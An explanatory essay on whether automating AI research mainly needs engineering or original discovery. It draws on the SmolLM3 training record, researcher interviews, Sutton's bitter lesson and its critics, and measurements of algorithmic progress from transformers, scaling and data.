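# Does automating AI research require original discovery, or mostly engineering?

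## What does AI research consist of, and where does discovery come in?

AI research and development (AI R&D) aims to make AI systems more capable, cheaper or more reliable. Most of it consists of writing software, preparing data and running experiments on large computers, though it occasionally produces a new approach to a problem. AI systems have recently taken on a large part of this work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a company figure from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Some researchers expect that systems able to do the engineering will soon do the whole job. Others hold that progress also depends on conceptual discoveries, which AI systems have so far made rarely, if ever, in this field.

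Much current AI R&D concerns language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters), and training adjusts them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 by the legal blog Inside Privacy. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts a task and learns from whether its attempts succeed. The architecture is the set of calculations the network performs and how they connect. The optimizer is the rule for changing each parameter at each step of training.

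### One research cycle

*Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (Takagi, 2023) divides research into forming a question, generating a hypothesis and verifying it. In AI, verification takes up most of the labor. One well-documented example is SmolLM3, a small language model with 3 billion parameters from the company Hugging Face. *The Smol Training Playbook* (Hugging Face, 2025) records how the team settled many details, including the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets the size of the optimizer's steps and normally shrinks toward the end of a run.

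The question arose because the usual schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve whose length has to match the length of the run. A team that later gets more computer time has to start again. An alternative, warmup-stable-decay (WSD), holds the rate constant for most of the run and drops it sharply at the end, so the team doesn't have to choose the stopping point in advance. The team hypothesized that WSD would do as well as cosine and planned three runs that differed only in the schedule: cosine, WSD with the drop over the last 10% of training, and WSD with the drop over the last 20%. The test model had 1 billion parameters and used 45 billion tokens of text, compared with 11 trillion tokens for the full-scale model. Such a test requires changing a few lines in a configuration file. Each run takes about a day and a half on eight H100s, Nvidia's AI training chips.

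Then somebody has to read the curves. Cosine was ahead through the middle of training, and anyone who had stopped there would have wrongly rejected WSD. The WSD runs improved almost in a straight line once their final drop began, and they caught up by the end. The team adopted WSD with the 10% drop, then tested how high the learning rate should be, this time training 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. A rate of 2×10⁻⁴ learned much faster than 1×10⁻⁴. A rate of 3×10⁻⁴ did slightly better still, but the team rejected it because it made a month-long run more likely to become unstable.

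Test results don't always determine what researchers decide. In another test, the team changed one setting so that the model would ignore unrelated documents packed into the same stretch of training text. Scores barely changed, but the team kept the new setting because it would speed up later training on long texts.

About 1 trillion tokens into the main run, the new model was scoring worse than its smaller predecessor had at the same point, although its prediction error was falling smoothly and no error message had appeared. The team suspected the code that splits a model across several chips, the one major component they had never tested separately. They trained a smaller model with and without the splitting and found that every chip had started from the same random seed, so parts of the network that should have begun with independent values began with correlated ones. The fix took a few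 lines of code, but the team had to restart the run from the beginning. Finding the bug was a small research cycle within the larger one, with its own hypothesis and controlled experiment.

The team ran over 100 test trainings. Tests and debugging used 161,280 chip-hours, compared with 276,480 for the main run. The largest companies devote a much larger share of their compute to exploration. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went into the final training runs of released models.

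The SmolLM3 story illustrates three of four research abilities that are easy to confuse. Execution means turning a chosen idea into results, such as by editing the configuration, running the test and tracking down the seed. Ideation means proposing hypotheses, methods or questions, whether or not they are new or good. Suggesting WSD was ideation even though other researchers had already published the schedule. Research taste is judgment about which problems to pursue, which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. When the problem is fixed, it narrows to experimental taste, which kept the team from dismissing WSD halfway through. Conceptual discovery means finding a new way to frame a problem or a new kind of method, rather than improving or recombining known ones. The team's work on SmolLM3's schedule and learning rate involved nothing close to this.

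Practitioners use these words loosely. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen of them separated ideation from execution, often expecting ideation to be harder to automate, but some spoke of "creativity" and others of "research taste". Two thought the bottleneck was validation, since a machine can easily generate ideas, but telling the good ones from the bad is hard. These problems differ because a system without taste might generate a good idea and fail to select it, while a system incapable of conceptual discovery wouldn't generate the idea at all.

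### A scale of novelty

New work in AI ranges from the trivial to the field-changing, and a rough scale with four steps covers most of it.

Tuning a known method involves the least discovery. Hugging Face's sweep over four learning rates on the 1-billion-parameter model was purely tuning. The highest rate ruined training almost immediately, the lowest made the model learn too slowly, and the two in between worked about equally well.

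The next kind of work is recombining known methods. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open language model, started with a standard design and tested changes to it one by one on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The changes included a different activation function, a different optimizer and the WSD schedule. It then combined the successful changes and tested them together on a larger model.

Inventing a method means adding a part that did not exist before, such as the recent optimizer Muon. Most developers use AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter individually. Muon instead updates a whole matrix of parameters together and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it.

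The highest level of AI research is reframing the field. The transformer, an architecture that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, did this for language. Earlier networks mostly read text one word at a time. The transformer processes a whole sequence at once and lets every position draw on the others through a mechanism called attention, which makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text. Nearly all large language models are still based on it.

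Researchers who grade the output of AI systems have built similar scales. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of experimental taste, sorts submissions into Tuned, Composed, Modified and Invented. A Modified submission changes the structure of a borrowed component, while an Invented one has at least one structural component that isn't in the literature. A contribution much smaller than the transformer can therefore count as Invented. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) grades the novelty of proposed methods from 1 to 5 and reserves the 5 for breakthroughs that establish a fundamentally new principle of computing, modeling or learning.

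The boundaries between these steps are not sharp. Attention was already several years old in 2017, when Vaswani and colleagues built a network around it and dropped word-by-word reading, so judged by its parts, the transformer looks partly like a recombination. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found something similar on a small scale in 252 solutions that AI agents produced for AI R&D tasks. Most of the solutions combined established techniques. The few that counted as novel contained no new technical building block either, but in each case the agent had noticed something particular about the task and used familiar parts in a way that standard approaches don't suggest. A grader who looks only at the parts would miss this novelty. Takagi raises the further difficulty that "new" always means new to somebody. A machine that faithfully follows human research methods may discover things that are new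 to it but well known to everyone else.

A high place on the scale also doesn't guarantee a large gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much compute various improvements save in small transformers. Common learning-rate schedules hardly differed, as one might expect of tuning. But the choice of optimizer also saved less than a factor of two, even though people have made real inventions there.

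### How researchers described the work in 2024

*Automation of AI R&D* (2024), by David Owen of Epoch AI, gives an early picture of how this work divides up. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for about an hour each. Three worked, or had recently worked, at large industrial laboratories; the others came from open-source projects, universities and a start-up. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses matter enormously to a project, but their accounts suggest that these take up little dedicated time. One explained that if the chosen topic is uninteresting, the rest of the project will be too. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One estimated that debugging, broadly defined, takes up around 70% of coding time.

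Owen listed tasks from the interviews and rated how easily AI might automate each. The table shows those ratings alongside examples from SmolLM3.

| Task | Example from SmolLM3 | Owen's rating (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Deciding to build a small model that runs on phones | Harder |
| Detailed planning | Choosing three runs that differ only in schedule | Unclear |
| Prototype engineering | Editing the configuration for a test | Easier |
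| Performance engineering | Restoring training speed after a slowdown | Unclear |
| Debugging | Tracing the shared random seed | Easier |
| Organizing large training runs | Allocating 384 chips | Unclear |
| Monitoring training runs | Watching speed and test scores | Easier |
| Analyzing results | Seeing that cosine's early lead would not last | Harder |

The rating for debugging probably overstates AI's ability. Several participants pointed out that bugs are much harder to find when they produce no error message, and the SmolLM3 seed bug was of this kind.

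When asked what AI would automate over the next five years, all eight participants named implementation (coding and debugging) ahead of creating hypotheses or analyzing results. Two expected agents that could carry out experiments from a plain description, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. The obstacles they listed were reliability, open-ended planning, reasoning over long contexts, deep reasoning and novelty. Four brought up reliability and only two brought up novelty, so originality was not the main worry even among those who doubted that automation was near. One participant questioned the division of labor itself, arguing that when the work is really new, writing the code yourself and keeping track of each decision is part of how you come to understand the problem. If that is right, researchers who hand over execution could lose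 some of the insight they need to form their next hypothesis.

Eight people is a very small sample, and Owen relied on their own estimates of how they spend their time. Still, two years on, the order they predicted looks right, though the pace most of them expected looks too slow. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), a shorter account of the same study, Owen reports that six of the eight doubted AI would soon be able to implement well-defined experiments and fix bugs on its own. By August 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic was reporting that AI completed 26% of its R&D work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

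### Past progress, future progress and present ability

Arguments about automating AI research often conflate the questions of what past progress needed, what future progress will need, and what AI can do now. An answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

Past progress in AI came partly from ideas like the transformer and partly from larger training runs and accumulated refinements. How much each contributed is a historical question, and the answer wouldn't settle what future progress needs. Even if every large step so far had rested on a human insight, the next few might come from tuning and scale, or the field might have used up the easy refinements and need new ideas more than before.

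Researchers disagree most sharply about whether future progress needs discovery. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, people at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path forward through incremental improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs would remove. But one professor pictured an enormous automated search over every choice that affects a model and saw nothing preventing it. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas, and added that nobody can reliably recognize such an idea in advance. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and the sample was not random, so the proportions mean little and the interviews are useful mainly for the reasons participants gave.

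Present ability is the easiest of the three to measure and the quickest to go out of date. Early results on novelty are evidence of a discovery gap, a difference between how well AI systems execute research and how well they make conceptual discoveries. In *TasteVal*, none of 540 submissions from 18 models counted as Invented. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), only 10.5% of AI-generated ideas, as labeled by a language model, contained a research question that was missing from the papers the systems had started from. But *TasteVal* and *Beyond Final Scores* both set tasks in which agents try to raise a score, which gives them little reason to invent anything if a known technique will do.

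This gap implies a limit on automation only if the field can't get far by tuning and recombining existing methods. Someone who infers from the 80% of code at Anthropic that full automation is close has to assume roughly the opposite. SmolLM3 partly supports both views. Its makers built a competitive small model by choosing among published methods and testing them carefully, which is how Jack Clark of Anthropic characterizes most AI research. They could do this because other people had already invented the methods.

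## Does the bitter lesson show that progress needs little human insight?

Human ideas, such as the methods behind SmolLM3, may matter less to AI than researchers like to think. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning, made this well-known argument in a short blog post, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). People at the leading laboratories now ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will improve by itself as computing power grows.

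### Sutton's argument

Sutton claims that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin, because the price of computation keeps falling. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a system mainly by adding knowledge to it, which usually works within a single project. But much more computation soon becomes available, and the hand-built knowledge then makes the system harder to scale.

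The essay covers four cases. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Programs succeeded at Go 20 years later by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, some entrants in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defense research agency, built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical models that did much more computation beat them, and neural networks later moved the field further in that direction. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes, and networks that learn from images have replaced them.

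Sutton sees the same pattern in all four. Building in knowledge helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from scaling up search (trying many possibilities) or learning (adjusting a system in response to data or experience). Sutton therefore advises researchers to stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or other minds, which are endlessly complex, and to build in only "meta-methods" that can find such things for themselves.

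### Knowledge of a domain and ideas about learning

This is advice about what to put into an AI system. It doesn't follow that people need no insight to devise the meta-methods.

Sutton's essay disparages knowledge about a particular domain, such as the chess rule that rooks belong on open files, but the winning methods in its four cases were ideas about how to search or learn. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton invented, is an idea of this kind. A chess program using it keeps a running prediction of whether it will win. When it captures a piece and the prediction rises, the rise acts as a reward, so the program can learn from a good move without waiting for the end of the game. The same procedure works for backgammon or any other task with a delayed outcome. Sutton writes that speech recognition improved when massive computation arrived "and a means was found to put it to good use",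 and finding that means was research. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast interview, Sutton says explicitly that AI needs "fancy algorithms", as long as they scale with computation.

History does suggest that a few such ideas can support a lot of progress. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview by Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton describes AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, as largely a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a much older backgammon program, plus one innovation in how it searched. On this account, insight is rare and reusable, which is a weaker claim than that progress can happen without it.

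Even the claim that domain knowledge loses to general methods depends on the time frame. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions per second, but Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, points out that it judged them using some 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge. One of these, about rooks blocked by a pawn that might soon capture something, was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware, and objects that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred. Some domain knowledge still helps. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who reports that standard deep learning is nearly hopeless on certain problems in particle physics until researchers build in the symmetries of the theory.

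### Brooks's reply

Within a week of Sutton's post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that learning systems had only moved human ingenuity to a different place. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard design for labeling images. People designed it to apply the same small filter at every position in a picture, which helps it recognize an object wherever the object appears. A network that had to learn this from examples would need many orders of magnitude more computation.

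Brooks found other cases in which human insight had moved to a different part of the work. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. No person would make this error, because people know that stop signs are red. Engineers could collect and label enough images to teach the network about color, but Brooks regards that as another way of building in knowledge. People also choose the network's structure and training procedure and design chips to suit it, and a fair comparison would count all this effort.

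Brooks is right that people were still contributing a lot, but his reply doesn't show how much ingenuity each step forward requires. One good network design can serve thousands of tasks, while a hand-written edge detector is useful for only a narrow set. Sutton also grants that modern vision systems still use the idea of convolution. Brooks also objected that chips were improving more slowly, but larger budgets and specialized hardware have so far more than made up for the slowdown.

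Machines can also take over some of the relocated work. In *AI-GAs*, Jeff Clune (2019) noted that automated search had already produced the best-performing network designs on two standard image benchmarks, despite years of intense effort by human designers. According to *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026), this success was narrower than it looked because the search overfit the benchmark it was optimizing.

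*The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) describes a case from another part of computer science that fits Brooks's description well. AI agents worked on consensus protocols, the rules by which separate computers agree on a shared record. The agents designed and implemented candidate protocols and produced formal arguments and counterexamples. People defined the performance goals and safety requirements, built the tests, guided the runs and interpreted the improvements. People had again shifted their ingenuity, this time from designing protocols to specifying and checking them.

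### Do language models follow the lesson?

Many researchers consider large language models the lesson's greatest success, since their performance rises predictably with training compute. Sutton is less sure. In the interview with Patel, Sutton agreed that these models exploit massive computation but added that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge, in the form of text. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Language models would then be another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed.

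Patel asked why researchers couldn't start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton conceded that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice people who start from human knowledge get locked into it and lose to those who use truly scalable methods. By 2026 he was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they made enormous scaling possible but were then limited by the finite supply of text.

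In *Animals vs Ghosts*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) accepts much of this criticism, since people write the text for pretraining, curate the later training data and tune the mixture of reinforcement learning tasks. But Karpathy doubts that anyone could do without a starting point of this kind. AlphaZero learned from nothing, but in a small, closed world. Even animals don't start from nothing, since a newborn zebra can run within minutes using abilities that evolution encoded in its DNA. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", a practical way to give billions of parameters a reasonable starting point. In this view, language models follow the bitter lesson well enough in practice, and the pure version is an ideal that researchers may never reach.

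The disagreement is partly about what counts as intelligence. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Sutton and Patel talked past each other because Sutton was thinking of infants while Patel was thinking of scientists and engineers.

Neither Sutton nor Patel thinks that current methods need only more computation. Sutton told Patel that when neural networks generalize well, it is because researchers kept trying designs until they found one that did. The usual training procedure finds a solution to the problems used in training, and nothing in it favors solutions that carry over to new ones. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to develop new learning algorithms. One of them continually adds randomly initialized units to a network so that it doesn't lose its ability to learn. No system of this kind has yet overtaken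 language models, but Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, is relying on conceptual discovery. In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel agreed that the field will need something like Sutton's approach, but he expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then develop that approach themselves.

### Research as one more domain

Patel's forecast depends on machines making the discoveries. A stronger reading of the bitter lesson applies it to AI research itself and predicts that they will. If search and learning outperformed human judgment in chess, Go, speech and vision, they may do so in AI research too.

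Clune set out this view two months after Sutton's essay. In computer vision, people first wrote whole programs by hand, then designed only the features and let a machine learn how to combine them, and finally let the machine learn everything. Clune expected the same to happen to "the machinery of machine learning itself". *AI-GAs* lists almost 60 components that a general AI might need, including convolution, attention and value functions (predictions of future reward). Researchers could build an algorithm that discovers network designs, learning rules and training environments, instead of inventing and combining the components by hand. Evolution shows that a simple process can produce intelligence, though it took what Clune calls unfathomable amounts of computation. Clune thought this path was more likely than hand design to produce general AI first, but was highly uncertain.

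Sutton's essay only partly supports the recursive reading. Sutton wants agents that can discover as people do, and he wants machines to search for good approximations to the world. But people still build in the search methods.

Some experiments have automated a piece of that remaining work. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) had a program learn the rule by which agents learn. The program trained only on toy problems, where it found its own substitute for value functions, and the resulting rule achieved reasonable scores on Atari video games. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) reported that searches with minimal built-in structure had still not beaten hand-made algorithms. Their own search explored a single component inside a mathematical framework that people had worked out. They then studied what it found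 and wrote a new algorithm as an explicit formula.

The recursive reading holds in general only if a machine can score progress toward the research goal, trials use few enough resources to run in large numbers, and the learner can apply its skill to new problems.

AI research meets the requirement for a score better than most sciences do. A team can fix the training compute and measure how well the model predicts text, which is enough to compare learning-rate schedules or optimizers. But *pAI/MSc* (2026), which presents a system for research on machine learning theory, argues that no single short-term score captures novelty, correctness and long-run value, partly because the importance of some papers becomes clear only years later. A system can also score well without having the ability the score was meant to measure. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, recalls that researchers took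 up chess because they believed a machine would need humanlike intelligence to win, but a machine later won without it. An automated researcher might similarly improve its benchmark score without finding anything that researchers can use elsewhere.

A score is least helpful when a new approach starts out worse than the old one. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is almost certain to happen with a new kind of learning algorithm, and that large laboratories can't accept the temporary loss. A search that kept only immediate gains would discard such an approach. Search and learning can overcome this problem in principle. Sutton observes that AlphaZero will sacrifice pieces for an advantage that appears much later. But it learned to do so by playing an enormous number of complete games, and research rarely allows so many trials.

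One small SmolLM3 test took a day and a half on eight chips. Deep Blue could have examined about 26 trillion chess positions in that time. A chess program can calculate what each move does to the board, while a researcher usually has to run an experiment to find out what a change does. Smaller tests cost less, but they can miss methods whose benefit grows with training compute. Cheaper computation won't necessarily let researchers run many more full-scale trials, because laboratories tend to spend the savings on larger models, so each trial costs as much as before.

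The learner doesn't have to be good at everything. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson but points out that a system can rely less on domain knowledge and still specialize in a domain. A system that only did AI research would be enough if its skill extended to research problems unlike those it had trained on. Learned learning rules often fail at this kind of transfer, as *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes. They also depend on what people give them to train on. A more recent rule, Disco103, was trained on 103 games designed by people. *GREMLIN* (2026) replaced the games with 16 selected environments generated by random neural networks. Its learned rule beat an untrained one on all 26 test games, but it is still unclear whether longer training would make it competitive.

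Language models are far more general. *SimpleEvol* (2026) applies Sutton's lesson to systems in which a language model invents algorithms, and argues for removing most of the hand-designed search procedure so that better models lead directly to better algorithms. But the model itself has learned from human work. In *When AI Designs AI* (2026), 88% of the component choices in the best agent-designed methods had already appeared in the human methods collected for comparison. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) points to a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He sees this as a sign that a general learner is still missing, since a humanlike learner could pick up these skills on the job.

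If such a learner did arrive, the lesson might stop applying, because it depends on computation growing exponentially while the supply of human researchers doesn't. Patel suggested to Sutton that AI researchers would multiply as fast as the chips they run on, so it might be worthwhile for millions of them to handcraft the kind of solutions that used to lose to more general methods. Sutton doubted that an already general system would need this help, but said the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and doesn't have to hold for the next 70.

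## How much past progress came from new ideas, and how much from scale, data and tuning?

Sutton drew the bitter lesson from four well-known cases. Other researchers have tried to estimate how much recent progress came from larger training runs and how much from everything else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three inputs: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the easiest to track, and for the largest models it has grown about fivefold a year. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain. That remainder can include the transformer, a better filter for web pages and a well-chosen learning rate, so we can infer little from its size alone about how many new ideas the field needed.

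### Measuring a better method

Researchers usually measure an improvement by its compute efficiency gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If method A needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain test score and method B needs 25, B's gain is fourfold. A team that switches to B can get the same result with less compute. It can also keep using 100 units and get a model as good as A would have produced with 400, provided B's advantage is still fourfold at that scale. Researchers then say that the team has 400 units of "effective compute".

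Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the target score researchers choose. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that older methods can reach an easy target with a modest amount of extra compute, which makes new methods look unimportant. If the target is hard, an older method might need an enormous amount of compute or never reach it. They calculated that this choice could change one earlier estimate of the pace of progress by around a factor of ten. To avoid relying on a single target, they fitted a statistical model to published results on ImageNet, a standard test of labeling photographs. They estimated that algorithms and compute had contributed about equally to progress since 2012, and that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

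In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023. They started with the relation between a model's size, the amount of text it is trained on and its loss, the standard measure of prediction error. They then multiplied size and text by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, as if newer models were larger and trained on more text than they were. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That compounds to an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold over the period, though growth in compute still contributed more to overall progress.

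The formula gives every model from the same year the same boost, whatever its size. Because this might be wrong, Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which newer methods could benefit more from scale. Those predicted the results about as well, so the historical data couldn't show which version was right. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods. One of the study's researchers later conceded, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that this is clearly false and that correcting for it might make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

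Other estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks on a common scale, and its main method implies that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The Epoch AI article's estimate, which includes the training that follows pretraining, is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. These figures all suggest rapid progress, but none identifies its cause. The article's author doubts that inventions alone could explain it. At tenfold a year, the language model DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier, but their designs are not very different.

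### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual inventions. In these tests, called ablations, they took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, retuned the learning rate, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

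Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function saved a factor of 1.17, and a newer way of encoding word order saved 1.44. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from changing where the network normalizes its internal values to keep them in a manageable range.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over pre-transformer language models, but the complete modern design was only 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old component performs especially badly in a network built around newer ones, so testing components one by one exaggerates their contributions. Including published estimates for better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the network's parameters for each token, raised the total to about 76-fold and left a 290-fold gap.

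Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation in scale-dependent improvements, which are methods whose benefit grows with training compute and may be invisible in small tests. The main example is the transformer. The standard design before it was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which carries forward a summary of the text it has processed so far. They trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformers and about 20 million for the LSTMs.

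Some of the loss is unavoidable because no model can predict text perfectly. In these experiments the avoidable part fell in proportion to C^-0.093 for the transformer and C^-0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's gain is the ratio of the two amounts, so it grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments the gain was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold for the training runs of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

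Later refinements, by contrast, barely affected how well the transformer scaled. A "retro" transformer, with four later changes undone, improved with compute almost as steeply as the modern one. The refinements reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant factor.

The paper identifies one other scale-dependent change, a new balance between model size and data. A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. Jared Kaplan and colleagues published influential guidance in 2020 that implied a developer with 100 times as much compute should make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that both should grow about tenfold. Following the earlier guidance wasted little compute at the model sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but more and more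 as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching using published formulas, assuming that developers had followed each recommendation in turn.

The table shows their estimates for 1.3×10^22 operations, a typical compute budget for a notable model in 2023. Because gains multiply, the shares are calculated on a log scale, by counting how many doublings each change contributed.

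| Change | Compute efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Together these come to about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of the older estimate. Two changes account for 88% of the total. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which summarizes the paper's first version, gives 91% because that version extrapolated to the larger budgets of 2025.

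The size of the total gain is much less certain than the ranking of its sources. The final experiments took three days on eight older chips, and Epoch AI objected that the first version extrapolated its results across five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two scaling exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curve fixed to match the measured loss at 10^16 operations. The transformer and the rebalancing still accounted for most of the gain in these variations. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers well but have made no comparable effort with large LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

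If the result is roughly right, much of what looked like steady invention was one idea yielding larger gains as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that get larger every year but never change in design. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't improve at all when measured against ordinary transformers. This fits the modest reading of the bitter lesson, in which insight is rare but reusable.

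The table may understate the gains from later refinements. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that mixture of experts saves a factor of two at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies in which the gain rises with compute, one estimating 7-fold at 10^22 operations and the other 20-fold at 10^20. The studies disagree on the size of the gain, but if either is right, mixture of experts is another scale-dependent idea.

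It is also hard to know what researchers would have found if budgets had stayed flat. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they may have developed methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. With fixed budgets, they might have looked for methods that work well in small models and found more of them. More compute can also make an idea easier to recognize. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by an obvious margin, whereas in a small test, a careful team could have mistaken the transformer's advantage for better tuning.

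### Gains from data

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of web text, so their experiments can't detect progress in data. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most recent improvement has come from better data. Millidge's best example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite an almost identical architecture and training setup. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on large amounts of synthetic (machine-written) mathematics, code and test-like questions. Millidge bases the argument on experience in the field, not measurements, and proposes testing it by training models with old and new recipes on both old and new data, using the same compute.

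Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published the results of almost exactly this experiment in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public model recipe (architecture, optimizer and training settings) and a public text dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, consists of text that a trained classifier selected from crawls of the whole web as likely to improve a model.

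Patel and Han trained all 49 combinations at one compute budget and followed a selection of them across budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 operations. They compared the models by average score on ten benchmarks rather than by loss, because some text is easier to predict than other text. At the largest budget, better data had produced a 12.0-fold efficiency gain since 2019, and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two hardly interacted, so a new recipe was useful even without new data. Adding a fixed bonus for the recipe and another for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores.

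The largest runs of 2025 used about 10 million times more compute than the largest in this experiment, and there are good reasons to expect a different balance at that size. Small models have so little capacity that junk text harms them a lot. A large model can absorb more text, and strict filtering may leave so little that it has to train on the same documents dozens of times. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. Recipe changes meant for large models, such as those that keep a long run stable, would show almost no benefit in a small one.

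The results also depend on the benchmarks, which were relatively easy and mostly multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on the Pile, which includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, scored worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, but a programming test might well have reversed that result. Patel and Han also tuned little besides the learning rate, and they didn't test synthetic data or material written by paid experts, which leading companies use heavily.

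A rougher calculation gives a similar result. Karpathy's small model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction in seven years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, proposes a plausible breakdown: 8-fold from better data, 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 2.5-fold from running the same calculations faster. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, and the essay's author disclaims expertise, but they show how the reduction could have happened without any new idea on the scale of the transformer.

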